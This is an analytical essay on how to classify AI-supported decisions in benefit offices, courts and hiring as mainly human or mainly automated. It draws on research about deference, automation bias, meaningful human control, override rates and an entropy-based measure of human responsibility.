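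In an AI-in-the-loop system, the human makes the decision and the AI supports her. For example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and the system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may reply that relieving the acute pain matters more, or she may change the prescription because the patient had not told her about the diabetes. Messages also pass in both directions between the recommender and a person, but the recommender uses the person's message to make its own decision.

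Natarajan and colleagues add that the physician's practice would exist without the AI. That is a useful clue but not a sufficient test, because benefit offices also existed before they had software. A stricter test would be whether the office could still decide its claims without the system, given its present staff and timetable. It could not if officers have only two minutes per file because the system does the evaluation.

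Their example tasks include fraud detection, where the AI flags suspicious transactions and humans confirm them, and treatment planning, where the AI generates candidate plans and a physician selects one and tailors it. They class the first as automation with a human in the loop and the second as collaboration with an AI in the loop. A human makes the final decision in both, so that can't be what separates them. One difference is that the physician can produce a plan that wasn't among the candidates. By that standard, variant B is closer to fraud detection if officers can only confirm or reverse a recommendation, and closer to treatment planning if they can also grant a claim for three months or ask for another document.

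The two kinds of system can also be nested. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that a human-in-the-loop system suits a well-defined problem, such as identifying drug interactions, while an AI-in-the-loop system suits the general diagnosis that includes it. In the benefit office, the system might match payslips to bank statements, with an officer correcting its mistakes, as part of a claim that the officer controls. The matching would then be classified as human-in-the-loop and the claim as a whole as AI-in-the-loop.

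Other researchers use the same labels differently. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) bases its labels on who does most of the work, so "human in the loop" means that the AI does a first pass and a human validates it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that the phrase often refers to training, where a person's input improves the model. It uses "machine-in-the-loop" for a system that advises while a human makes the final decision. Because usage varies, readers can't tell who decides when an office promises only "a human in the loop".

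### A formal version

Chiodo and colleagues give a more exact account using computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. They start with an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and continue with the answer. The program represents the decision procedure as its designers built it, and the human is the oracle, supplying answers that the designers could not program in advance. Despite the name, her answers need not be right, or even consistent.

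They then define a real query as a question to the human at which the computation can branch, where the branches don't all have the same set of possible outcomes. An emergency stop doesn't count, because it ends the process without producing an outcome.

Set-ups fall into three classes according to the number of real queries. We write x for the file, m for what the machine computes and h for how the human answers.

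- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The outcome is m(x), unless the human stops the process. In mathematical terms the machine computes a total function, which means that it has an output for every input without her help.
- Endpoint action has one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the outcome: h(m(x)). This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a whole problem into a single question for the oracle.
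- Involved interaction has more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The human's first answer is a₁ = h(m₁(x)), her second is a₂ = h(m₂(x, a₁)), and so on, until the machine produces an outcome that can depend on all of them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which lets a program consult the oracle repeatedly and use each answer in working out the next question.

A route planner can belong to any of the three. It may present one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. Or the driver may enter "I want to visit my sibling" and answer questions about when, with whom and with what luggage, after which the planner may suggest the train.

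In the benefit office, one extra option for the officer can change the class. An officer who can only approve or halt a recommended refusal is doing trivial monitoring, but if she can also change it to a grant, her role is an endpoint action. Even halting is less trivial if a colleague then decides the file afresh, because it can lead to a different outcome, so the class depends on where one takes the process to end.

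Trivial monitoring means that the system decides, since no answer from the human can replace the system's outcome with a different one. The human may tire, trust automated output too readily (automation bias) or lack the courage to halt a process, so the system's errors may go unchecked. Chiodo and colleagues put the Uber car in this class.

In endpoint action, the human decides, but only the question that the machine has prepared. The outcome depends on a single judgement, which an unclear output, a bad interface or too little time can spoil, and no later check will catch the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues give Notre-Dame as an example. The human may also give up the role of decision-maker. SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, supplied scores to banks, which appeared to make the lending decisions. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the banks relied on the scores so heavily that the arrangement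 reverted to trivial monitoring. If a bank accepts everyone above a threshold and rejects everyone below it, h is itself a fixed rule, and h(m(x)) is a total function again.

Involved interaction gives the human the most power. Chiodo and colleagues think it would have kept the banks from slipping back, because nobody can answer a question such as what to use in place of a missing credit history by simply approving. That seems too optimistic if the system also suggests an answer. They acknowledge other weaknesses, including unclear roles, tiredness, biases that build up over many answers, and a machine that adapts to its user in unintended ways. They also warn that many exchanges can hide superficial engagement.

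So the number of questions is a poor guide to the amount of back-and-forth. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are equivalent, in theory, to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options. People can answer twenty questions but can't use a list that long. Even so, a long questionnaire involves less back-and-forth than its length suggests. Questions also can't be judged separately. Suppose a machine has to guess n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. Asking whether m is even rules out no value of n, so it isn't a real query. Asking next whether k is even is a real query, because the two answers together reveal whether n is even. The second question would also rule out nothing if asked alone.

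Chiodo and colleagues describe a further trade-off, in which more real queries expose more of the process but make it harder to trace which contribution produced the result. In the class that gives the human the most power, it is therefore hardest to tell how much of it she used.

### A long conversation

Suppose an officer is unsure about a self-employed applicant with an irregular income and discusses the claim with a language model. She first writes that she is inclined to grant it. The model replies that the case is close and mentions a gap in the invoices. She explains the gap, and the next reply raises a different doubt. After forty messages, she refuses the claim in a letter that repeats the model's last message almost word for word.

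All four features suggest a human decision. Her view came first, the exchange went both ways, it consisted of evidence and argument, and nothing would have happened without her approval. The conversation would also count as an involved interaction, provided her answers could affect its outcome. Yet the system may have led her to its conclusion by raising one doubt after another.

Some evidence suggests that long exchanges with an AI system can leave people making few of the decisions themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with questions like "what should I say", and appeared to send the text with little or no change. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, writing that "it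 wasn't me". Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These cases involved private matters rather than official decisions, and the researchers often couldn't observe what people did after the chat.

The communication criterion can deal with the romantic scripts. Despite the hundred messages, in every round the user only reports the latest reply and asks for the next text. This does not meet Irons and colleagues' condition that both sides adapt as they go.

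The officer's case is harder because she did respond to each point. If a colleague had changed her mind with the same arguments, we would still call the refusal hers. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't treat deference as a problem in itself. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compares the options people rated highest before and after talking to an AI agent. This comparison would show that the officer moved from granting to refusing, but not whether the arguments convinced her or she just stopped resisting.

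She may also have done some of each. *Creation of a new clinical framework* summarises a 1999 framework by Charles and colleagues for decisions between physicians and patients, in which a single encounter can move from one model of decision-making to another. The officer might have deliberated during the first ten messages and gradually given in over the last thirty, and one label for the whole conversation would then hide the change.

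### A short instruction

Suppose an officer reads a file, visits the applicant at home, and types "grant in full from 1 March". The system calculates the amount, writes the letter and starts the payments. Only one short message passed between them, from the officer to the system, but the decision is clearly hers.

The formal scheme doesn't fit this case well. In the route-planner example, the driver types in a destination, but Chiodo and colleagues still class the set-up as trivial monitoring because the planner makes no real query after that. This makes sense for studying how people oversee a running machine. But a decision process begins when someone frames the question, so an analysis that starts only after the officer has typed her instruction omits the step that settled the claim.

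A short instruction can settle a decision. If the only possible outcomes are grant and refuse, one word is enough. "Decide this claim fairly" is about as long as the officer's instruction but leaves both outcomes open. The classification should therefore depend on how many outcomes remain possible once the system has the instruction. A driver who enters a destination has decided where to go but left the choice of roads to the planner, so one short message can go with a human decision about the destination and an automated decision about the route.

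The officer's message also doesn't show where its wording came from. If she had copied "grant in full from 1 March" from a recommendation on another screen, the system would have received the same words.

### What a record of the exchange can prove

A complete record of the exchange can rule out a human decision more easily than it can establish one. If an officer gave no instruction beforehand, and no answer she could give would have changed the outcome for this applicant, she didn't make the decision, whatever her job title. We can conclude this without knowing her reasons. But if the record shows that she gave her own view first, received evidence and could reply to it, this proves only that she had a good opportunity to decide.

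Whether an officer made the decision herself depends on how she understood the model's messages. Two officers could have identical conversations with the model, including the final "refuse". When the applicant asks why, one officer explains that the invoices put his income above the limit in ten months out of twelve, while the other can only answer that the model reached that conclusion after a long discussion.

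## Whose reasons justify the outcome

The two officers who had identical conversations with the model differ only in their justificatory links to the refusal. A justificatory link is the relation between an outcome and the reasons offered for it, including who holds those reasons. An officer who follows a recommendation to refuse a claim may have any of three such links to the refusal:

- Independent reasons: she has worked out from the file that the applicant doesn't qualify, and would think so without the recommendation.
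- Endorsed reasons: the system drew her attention to something she had missed, such as a second income, and she has checked it, understands why it matters and agrees that it justifies a refusal.
- Deference: her only reason is that the system recommended a refusal.

An officer with endorsed reasons got them from the system, but she can defend the refusal without mentioning the system, just as she could after a tip from a colleague. Many officers will fall somewhere in between. For example, they may understand one of the system's two grounds and take the other on trust.

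In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use "reason" in a minimal sense that is enough for classifying decisions. Information is a system's reason for a recommendation if it plays a certain role in producing the recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of anything.

### From deference to automation

Deference is the link that most threatens the officer's claim to have decided. The argument that it makes a decision dominantly automated runs as follows:

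1. Whoever or whatever weighs the considerations that settle an outcome mainly makes the decision.
2. An officer who defers weighs no considerations for or against the outcome.
3. The system does weigh them, at least in the thin sense.
4. So when an officer defers, the system mainly makes the decision.

Premise 1 is false as it stands. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) imagine a judge who settles a bail hearing by flipping a coin. The judge has made a decision, and a disgraceful one, without weighing any considerations. The premise is more plausible if it covers only outcomes that someone or something settled by weighing considerations, good or bad. For example, an officer who refuses a claim because she dislikes the applicant's accent has still made the decision herself.

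An officer who has seen the system handle hundreds of similar claims correctly has a good reason to follow it. This doesn't refute premise 2, because a reason to trust the system is not a reason to refuse this applicant. It would have supported a grant equally well if the system had recommended one. The same is true of less admirable reasons. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them anyway because doing so reduced their own professional risk. A judge who thinks this way has a reason to follow the score whatever it is.

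Premise 3 usually holds, but a recruiter who accepted every score from the municipality's recruitment tool unread would sometimes have been deferring to the human evaluator behind it. An officer or recruiter who defers did not mainly make the decision, but finding out who or what did requires examining how the output was produced.

With premise 1 restricted, the argument works for the ordinary case in which a system has processed the applicant's data and an officer adopts the result. If premise 1 covered every kind of reliance on a machine, the argument would apply to far too many decisions.

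### Knowing and mere conformity

People constantly rely on experts, institutions and devices that they don't understand. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira defends this practice. He separates what people need to know to follow an instruction from what they need to know to see its point. Someone told to close a door needs to know which door it is and how the latch works, but not that closing it will stop a draught.

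Knowing conformity requires knowing both how to comply and why. An officer with independent or endorsed reasons meets this standard, but one who defers knows only how to comply and so shows mere conformity.

Mere conformity can succeed because there is often more than one way to reach the same end. A child who understands burns avoids a hot stove because of the heat. A child who only knows that a parent has forbidden it avoids the stove because of the parent. Neither gets burnt. Ferreira builds this into a model with four parts, which he applies to a bank manager who decides on business loans:

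- The practice is lending to businesses.
- The end is to approve the applicants who are likely enough to repay and refuse the others.
- The privileged method, which shows why the end is worth reaching, is to establish each applicant's prospects.
- The alternative method is to follow an algorithm that sorts applicants by their similarity to past borrowers.

The algorithm may, for example, combine customer reviews with so many other factors that nobody can follow how it weighs them. As long as it sorts applicants correctly often enough, the manager can do her part in lending without understanding how it works.

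Ferreira argues that allowing mere conformity is a positive good. If people never followed guidance they didn't understand, they could reach only the ends they can reason their way to. Following it lets them reach other ends as well, provided the process works. If the process is defective they fail, but he thinks they would have failed without it too. This last step is doubtful for the benefit office, because its officers can read the files themselves. A defective system could produce wrongful refusals that the officers would have avoided without it.

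He acknowledges some drawbacks. A manager who knows that customer reviews count, but not how much, can't work out what to do in a case the algorithm doesn't cover. A manager who wrongly believes that only reviews count is worse off, because she will draw confident but mistaken conclusions. Conformity alone is also not enough when the aim includes the participants' own understanding, as in education and, some have argued, legal judgement.

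None of this means that the manager makes the decision. Ferreira asks whether relying on such a process is appropriate, and the manager may be right to follow the algorithm even though it does most of the deciding. He calls this a division of deliberative labour, in which people benefit from deliberation they could not reproduce. He also denies that following a machine's recommendation is a collective action, just as gardening when the sun is out is not a joint commitment with the weather.

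### The laboratory result

One of Ferreira's examples leads to a harder problem. He follows medical advice although he could understand the reasons for it only by training as a doctor. Doctors rely on their equipment in much the same way. Suppose a patient is tired and constantly thirsty, and his doctor sends a blood sample to a laboratory, where an analyser finds a very high glucose level. The doctor diagnoses diabetes, although she couldn't explain how the analyser works and her only reason for believing the figure is that the laboratory reported it.

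The doctor surely made that diagnosis. Her position is not unusual, since Grant and colleagues cite London's observation that doctors are very often unable to explain how their diagnostic methods work. If any deference made a decision dominantly automated, machines would have been making a large share of medical diagnoses for decades.

The natural reply is that the doctor defers on one premise, the glucose figure, and then reaches the conclusion herself. She combines the figure with the patient's symptoms and history, and she could accept it but conclude that his steroid tablets had raised it. By contrast, an officer who adopts the recommendation "refuse" has no further conclusion to draw. This suggests testing whether the person could accept the output as correct and still reasonably reach a different outcome.

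I think the reply succeeds, but whether an output is a premise or a verdict depends on the question.

 

Grant and colleagues separate fact-finding, which establishes what someone is like, from decision-making, which settles how to treat them given the facts. A diagnosis is fact-finding. If an AI system reads a scan and reports cancer, and the doctor simply accepts this, the diagnosis is mainly the system's work. But when the doctor and patient then choose between surgery and waiting, the report is only a premise in their reasoning. The diagnosis can therefore be dominantly automated and the choice of treatment dominantly human.

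The form of the system's output doesn't settle whose reasons justify the outcome either. Suppose the benefit system reports only a household's monthly income, and the law refuses anyone above a fixed limit. The figure looks like mere evidence, but an officer who accepts it has nothing left to decide. Conversely, an officer may treat the recommendation "refuse" as one input to her own reasoning and weigh it against what she learned on a home visit.

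### When the human and the system disagree

If deference is the problem, an obvious remedy is to show the officer the reasons for the system's recommendation. Baum and colleagues argue for this on grounds of moral responsibility, which they define as being fittingly blamed or praised. They rely on an epistemic condition that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant descriptions. For example, someone who turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is not directly responsible for the harm.

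Their main character is Herbert, a human resources manager who uses an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to think that it isn't. When he follows its recommendation to reject an applicant called April, he knows that he is rejecting her but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation had shown him that the system gave great weight to April's university, hobbies and postcode, he might have noticed that these were proxies for race.

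In a second version of the case, Herbert has read the ten best-ranked applications himself and put April in his top three because of her experience, grades and languages. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected that applicants with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either keeping or rejecting her would be arbitrary.

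Baum and colleagues conclude that a system without explanations is pointless when it agrees with the human and undermines the human's responsibility when it disagrees. This conclusion seems too strong, since agreement can reassure a hesitant manager, and they concede that track records sometimes help to resolve a disagreement. But Herbert can't tell from a track record whether this is one of the cases the system gets wrong.

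They argue that Herbert needs a reason explanation, which identifies the information that counted for or against April, how much it counted, and whether anything strengthened or cancelled it. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but regards a rich and well-connected family as an asset. If the system reported only that it would have recommended April without the bribe, he couldn't tell which of these roles the bribe had played, or where his assessment differed from the system's.

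A reason explanation matters for classification mainly because it makes endorsed reasons possible. Without one, if Herbert keeps April in the running, the outcome rests on her experience and grades, which are reasons he holds. The decision is then mainly his, even if it was arbitrary to trust himself over the system. If he instead rejects her against his own assessment, the only reason he can give is that the system ranked her lower. The rejection is therefore dominantly automated, even though the same person sees the same screen in both cases.

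### Consideration for the person affected

Explaining a decision is not enough to make it acceptable. The judge who flips a coin wrongs the defendant even if she openly admits how she decided. Grant and colleagues therefore focus on duties of consideration, which require decision-makers to respond properly to the moral claims that people have on how others decide about them. They distinguish three kinds:

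- Evidential consideration governs fact-finding. In one example, a defendant has a long criminal record and a high risk score, but a neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. The risk tool can't take this into account, so the judge must.
- Practical consideration governs what follows from the facts. An employer who has promised a new post to an employee must give the promise weight, which a system that ranks candidates may fail to do.
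- Agential consideration requires a full moral agent to do the deciding, in good faith and with care.

They support agential consideration with a thought experiment in which a court replaces each juror with a computer model that always applies the same rules and reaches the same verdict as that juror. The content of the reasoning is unchanged, but they find the policy objectionable because no fellow citizen takes responsibility for convicting the defendant.

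A system could in principle meet the evidential and practical duties, so meeting them is weak evidence of who decided. Agential consideration is much more relevant to the classification. The juror models show that even when a human and a system have exactly the same reasons, it can still matter which of them decides on those reasons. Grant and colleagues also say that if a human defers without further thought, including her makes no meaningful difference. A judge who examines the case carefully can still give full consideration after consulting a recommendation. They largely decline to say what happens between these extremes, where most officers probably work.

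However, a breach of the duty doesn't prove that a decision was automated. An officer who refuses a claim because of the applicant's accent fails to consider the applicant properly, but she still makes the decision herself.

### Tracking and tracing

Another approach is to ask whether a system is under meaningful human control, an idea that emerged from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) examines the version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed in 2018. Their version has two conditions, both of which apply to the software together with the people and institutions around it.

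The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. For example, a self-driving car should respond to its passenger's wish to be home for the football, but also to his wish to arrive safely and to the traffic laws. The tracing condition requires at least one human who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. That person needs suitable training and a real opportunity to act, so an organisation can't satisfy the condition just by naming someone.

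A decision could meet both conditions and still be dominantly automated. Suppose the system in variant C responds to illness, debt and family circumstances just as good officers would, and a trained manager understands it and accepts responsibility for it. An unflagged refusal then rests on human reasons, in the sense that humans care about them, but no human has applied them to this applicant.

Kozlovski objects that reasons often fail to determine what to do. He calls this reasons underdetermination, where neither option is better but they aren't equally good either. One example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is the choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Another is a commander who faces a mutiny over unpaid wages and could negotiate or punish. More computing power would not reveal the best response, because several responses are defensible.

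This is a problem for tracking because a system can't follow the balance of reasons when it doesn't favour one option. It is also a problem for tracing. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A and cites A's age, the doctor still can't explain why patient B should not have had it, since other factors favoured B. She would need to know how the system weighed those factors against A's age.

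The objection also makes an officer's endorsement of a reason weaker evidence that she made the decision. Suppose she can award one hardship payment and two families apply. The system recommends the family with a sick child, and she checks the facts and agrees that this is a good reason. But if it had recommended the other family, which faces eviction, she would have agreed with that too. Her reason justifies the payment, but the system's recommendation determined which family got it.

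The officer could make the choice her own by comparing both families and committing to one. Kozlovski describes Ruth Chang's view that such a commitment can create a reason for the chosen option. An officer who sees only the recommended family's file cannot make such a commitment.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Explanations and conditions of control make little difference if officers follow the system regardless. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a system's output, or lack of output, without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they consider that evidence and follow the system anyway.

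Suppose a tenancy agreement in the file shows that a recommended refusal is wrong. An officer with weak bias never opens the agreement, while an officer with strong bias reads it, sees that the applicant seems to qualify, and still refuses the claim because the system recommended it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples and sometimes abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's incorrect one.

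They reserve the word "deference" for strong bias and treat weak bias as negligence. This distinction makes sense for assigning blame, because neglecting to look is a different fault from giving the system too much authority. But both officers adopt the output because the system gave it, without judging the reasons for it themselves, so both refusals have the deference link.

Strong bias shows that it isn't enough for an officer to hold reasons. This officer's own reasons support a grant, so the refusal doesn't rest on them. An auditor who found her careful notes on the tenancy agreement might wrongly take them as proof that she made the decision.

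A decision can also be dominantly automated without any bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognise it without unreasonable effort. An officer with an impossible workload therefore does not count as biased, and neither does one whose file contains nothing against the recommendation. They also accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they can't check. In all these cases the officer may be blameless, but she still contributes no reason for the outcome.

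### Values that nobody judged

An officer can check every fact and still not examine an important part of the decision. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), a non-peer-reviewed preprint by the founder of an AI company, describes a recruiter whose firm has trained a system on its past hiring records. The system predicts which applicants will be "high performers" and ranks them. The recruiter may override the ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off each decision. But she has never asked what "high performer" measures or whether the firm should be looking for it.

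Walton concludes that she has control but not authorship, which he defines as exercising judgement over the values that frame a decision. The problem may get worse as systems improve, because a good track record makes it reasonable to stop checking.

Authorship is too demanding a test for classifying decisions. A clerk who applies the savings limit by hand has not judged whether the limit is fair, but she still decides the claim. Nearly everyone who works in an institution applies standards that someone else chose.

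The clerk at least knows what the standard is. She can say that the household has more savings than permitted, and anyone can check this. If the recruiter agrees that an applicant looks like a high performer but can't say what the phrase means, she hasn't endorsed a reason. So an officer or recruiter can endorse reasons without approving of the standard, but she has to understand it.

### Reasons invented afterwards

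Asking an officer for her reasons may not reveal which link she has, because she may invent them. Suppose she confirms a refusal without reading the file. When the applicant complains, she opens it, notices some irregular invoices, and cites them in her reply. She need not be lying. Grant and colleagues note that psychological research, including work that grew out of studies of split-brain patients, casts serious doubt on how reliably people can observe their own decision-making.

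An invented reason can be a good one. Kozlovski imagines that a system recommends rejecting April because of her skin colour, and that it later emerges that she forged her diploma. The forgery would have justified the rejection, but it wasn't why anyone rejected her. If Herbert reopened the case and rejected her because of the forgery, that would be a new decision, mainly his, and it wouldn't change how the original one is classified.

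The system's explanation may be invented too. Baum and colleagues require a reason explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation. Kozlovski warns that explanations from a secondary model may be merely plausible narratives, and that the reasoning steps a language model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. If an officer checks the facts in such an explanation and refuses the claim because of them, her refusal rests on reasons she holds, even though the system reached its recommendation in another way. But the false explanation may have kept her from noticing a bias in the system that would have made her look more closely.

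Notes the officer made before she saw the recommendation are better evidence than a letter she wrote after a complaint. Ferreira's point about unfamiliar cases suggests another check. An officer who really refused the claim because of irregular invoices should be able to say what she would have done if only two had been irregular, and her other decisions should roughly fit her answer. Someone who invented the reason will find this harder.

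### When either set of reasons would have been enough

Sometimes the officer and the system both have real reasons, and either set would have been enough. Suppose she finds in a file that the applicant's income is too high, while the system recommends refusal because of undeclared savings. She would have refused the claim without the system, and would have followed its recommendation if she had no reasons of her own. Counterfactual influence, the difference a contribution makes to the outcome, is then zero for both. Baum and colleagues note a similar puzzle about responsibility. When several people independently do enough to cause a harm, none of them could have prevented it alone, so none of them seems responsible.

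The officer, the system or both must have decided the claim, so it is better to ask which reasons produced the refusal. If nothing happens without the officer's approval, and she refused because of the income before she looked at the recommendation, the decision is mainly hers and the system's reasons were only a backup. If the refusal goes out on Friday unless she stops it, and she reads the file, agrees and does nothing, her reasons were the backup. If the office refuses a claim whenever either of them finds against it, and both do so at the same moment, the decision may be equally shared.

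Agreement can also make the officer's reasons look stronger than they were. She may sincerely believe that the income alone would have led her to refuse, but she has only considered it alongside a recommendation to refuse. If the system had recommended a grant, she might have judged the income borderline and granted the application. A file on which they agreed can't show whether her reasons would have been enough, because that depends on what she does when the system disagrees.

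## Measuring how far the human changes the outcome

To learn what its officers do when they disagree with the system, an office can start with the override rate, the share of cases in which the officer departs from the system's recommendation. The software already holds the data needed to calculate it. Suppose variant B has run for a month and 960 of 1,000 outcomes match the recommendation. The override rate is 4%, which looks like strong evidence that the system makes the decisions.

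### What forty overrides can mean

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the officers might have reached the same answers without any advice. If they would also have matched the recommendation in 960 files without seeing it, the advice may have changed nothing. If they would have matched it in only 820, and the 40 files where they overrode it are among the other 180, the advice changed 140 outcomes.

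How many outcomes the advice changes depends partly on which recommendations officers override. An officer may reject a recommendation even though she would have made the same decision without seeing it, for example because a clumsy explanation made her suspicious. If all 40 overrides were like this, the advice would have changed 220 outcomes in the office with 820 blind matches, 180 towards the recommendation and 40 away from it. In the office with 960 blind matches, it would have changed 80.

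The override rate measures the officers' counterfactual influence, at least when the only outcomes are grant and refuse. If the office removed its officers and carried out every recommendation, 40 outcomes would change. The system's counterfactual influence depends on what would happen if the office removed the system instead, which the override rate doesn't show. Classifying the decisions requires both numbers, because the labels "dominantly human" and "dominantly automated" depend on how the two contributions compare.

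When the officer and the system look at the same evidence, we should expect a high match rate with little influence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes the value of a system's advice on its own from its marginal value, which is how much the advice improves on the best decision someone could make with what she already knows. A system that mostly repeats the officer's evidence has little marginal value, however accurate it is. If the benefit system accurately reads the same payslips as the officers, the two will usually agree, and removing either would make little difference.

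The override rate also depends on how much extra work an override takes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group marked significantly fewer figures as wrong. An office that requires officers to write a paragraph justifying each override, but lets them confirm without explanation, can expect its override rate to fall even if the officers' opinions stay the same.

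Finally, the override rate is an average, so it can hide differences between officers. If ten officers handle 100 files each, 40 overrides give a rate of 4%. But all 40 might come from one officer, who overrides the recommendation in 40% of her files while the other nine never do.

### A court that withheld the recommendation at random

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) obtained the missing number in a real court. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed a recommendation for every case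 but gave it to the judge only in randomly selected hearings.

| | Hearings | Decisions matching the recommendation | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the recommendation | 943 | 659 | 69.9% |
| Judge saw the recommendation | 948 | 716 | 75.5% |

So the recommendation raised the match rate by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge would have matched most of those recommendations without seeing them. The 75.5% match rate therefore doesn't show that the tool was deciding three cases out of four.

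The 5.6 points are a net figure. If the recommendation moved the judge towards the recommended decision in some hearings and away from it in others, the two effects partly cancel out, and the comparison can't separate them. It also can't identify the hearings in which the recommendation changed the decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice had no clear effect on the judge's error rate. They also found that following the tool alone would have been worse, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, finds that the effects of such tools on pretrial and sentencing outcomes have so far been less impressive than some hoped and less damaging than some feared. It also says that researchers have barely begun to explain why judges override recommendations.

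### A formula for the human share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a single number for the human's contribution. It calls this number causal responsibility, meaning the human's actual influence on outcomes rather than duty or blame.

The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before one learns it. If an office grants half of all claims, guessing the next outcome is as hard as guessing a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If it grants nine claims in ten, guessing is easier and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it grants every claim, the entropy is 0. For an outcome X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is:

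H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, which Douer and Meyer write as H(X/Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who already knows Y. They define the human's responsibility for the final action Z as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The Y terms cover everything the automation did: the information it acquired (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). When a person sees one output Y and then makes the final choice X, the formula reduces to:

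Resp(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. The result is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after one learns what the system did. The model has no source of variation besides the system and the human, so Douer and Meyer attribute the remainder to the human and call it her unique share. It is unique because it excludes anything one could predict from the system's output, even if she worked it out herself. The share is 0 if the output determines the outcome and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it.

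Suppose the benefit system recommends 500 grants and 500 refusals, and officers override 4% of each kind. The outcomes still split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation faces only a 4% chance of a surprise:

H(X/Y) = −0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 ≈ 0.19 + 0.06 ≈ 0.24 bits

Dividing by 1 bit gives a human share of about 0.24.

The human share also depends on how predictable the outcomes are, so a share of 0.24 doesn't mean officers decided 24% of the claims. If the system had recommended 900 grants and 100 refusals, and officers had again overridden 4% of each, there would still have been 40 overrides. But the outcomes would have been easier to guess from the start, with an entropy of about 0.56 bits, so the human share would have been about 0.43. Offices with different mixes of claims therefore can't compare their scores directly.

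Douer and Meyer apply the model to an imagined weapon system that classifies objects as targets and involves a human operator before it fires. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is, and they measure skill by how well each side tells targets from other objects. When the system is more than twice as skilled as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, even though she always has the final say. When they are equally skilled, her share is 60–80% if both are poor at the task but 40–60% if both are good, because a good system's output is worth using.

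They conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. Their calculation gives the same share to an operator who must authorise each shot and to one who can only abort it. That result depends on leaving time out of the model, since the two arrangements differ most when people are busy.

### Coins, slips and contrarians

An officer who ignores her screen and tosses a coin for every claim gets a score of 1, the highest possible. That is partly right, because the system contributes nothing to her outcomes and she does make the decisions, as did the judge who flipped a coin at the bail hearing. But her score isn't evidence of human judgement.

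Mistakes also raise the score. Suppose an officer means to confirm every recommendation but clicks the wrong button in 4% of files. She gets 0.24, the same as a colleague who read every file and found 40 errors. An officer who reverses every recommendation has an override rate of 100% but a score of 0, because the recommendation perfectly predicts her decision. The formula gives no score for an officer who refuses every claim, because it divides 0 by 0.

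The court trial provides a more realistic test. Ben-Michael and colleagues don't use the ResQu formula, but their published counts are enough to apply it. The human share comes to about 0.83 in the hearings where the judge saw the recommendation and about 0.91 in those where the judge didn't. The second figure should be 1 if the formula measures influence, because an unseen recommendation can't influence the decision. It is lower because the judge and the tool both respond to the arrested person's criminal record, so their answers partly coincide, and the formula reduces the human share when they do.

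The number measures how unpredictable the outcomes are to someone who knows the system's output. To learn about influence, one has to compare it with the score of people who worked without seeing that output, as with the drop from 0.91 to 0.83. The formula alone also can't distinguish the two benefit offices. With an even split of recommendations, both score 0.24, although the advice may have changed 140 outcomes in one and none in the other.

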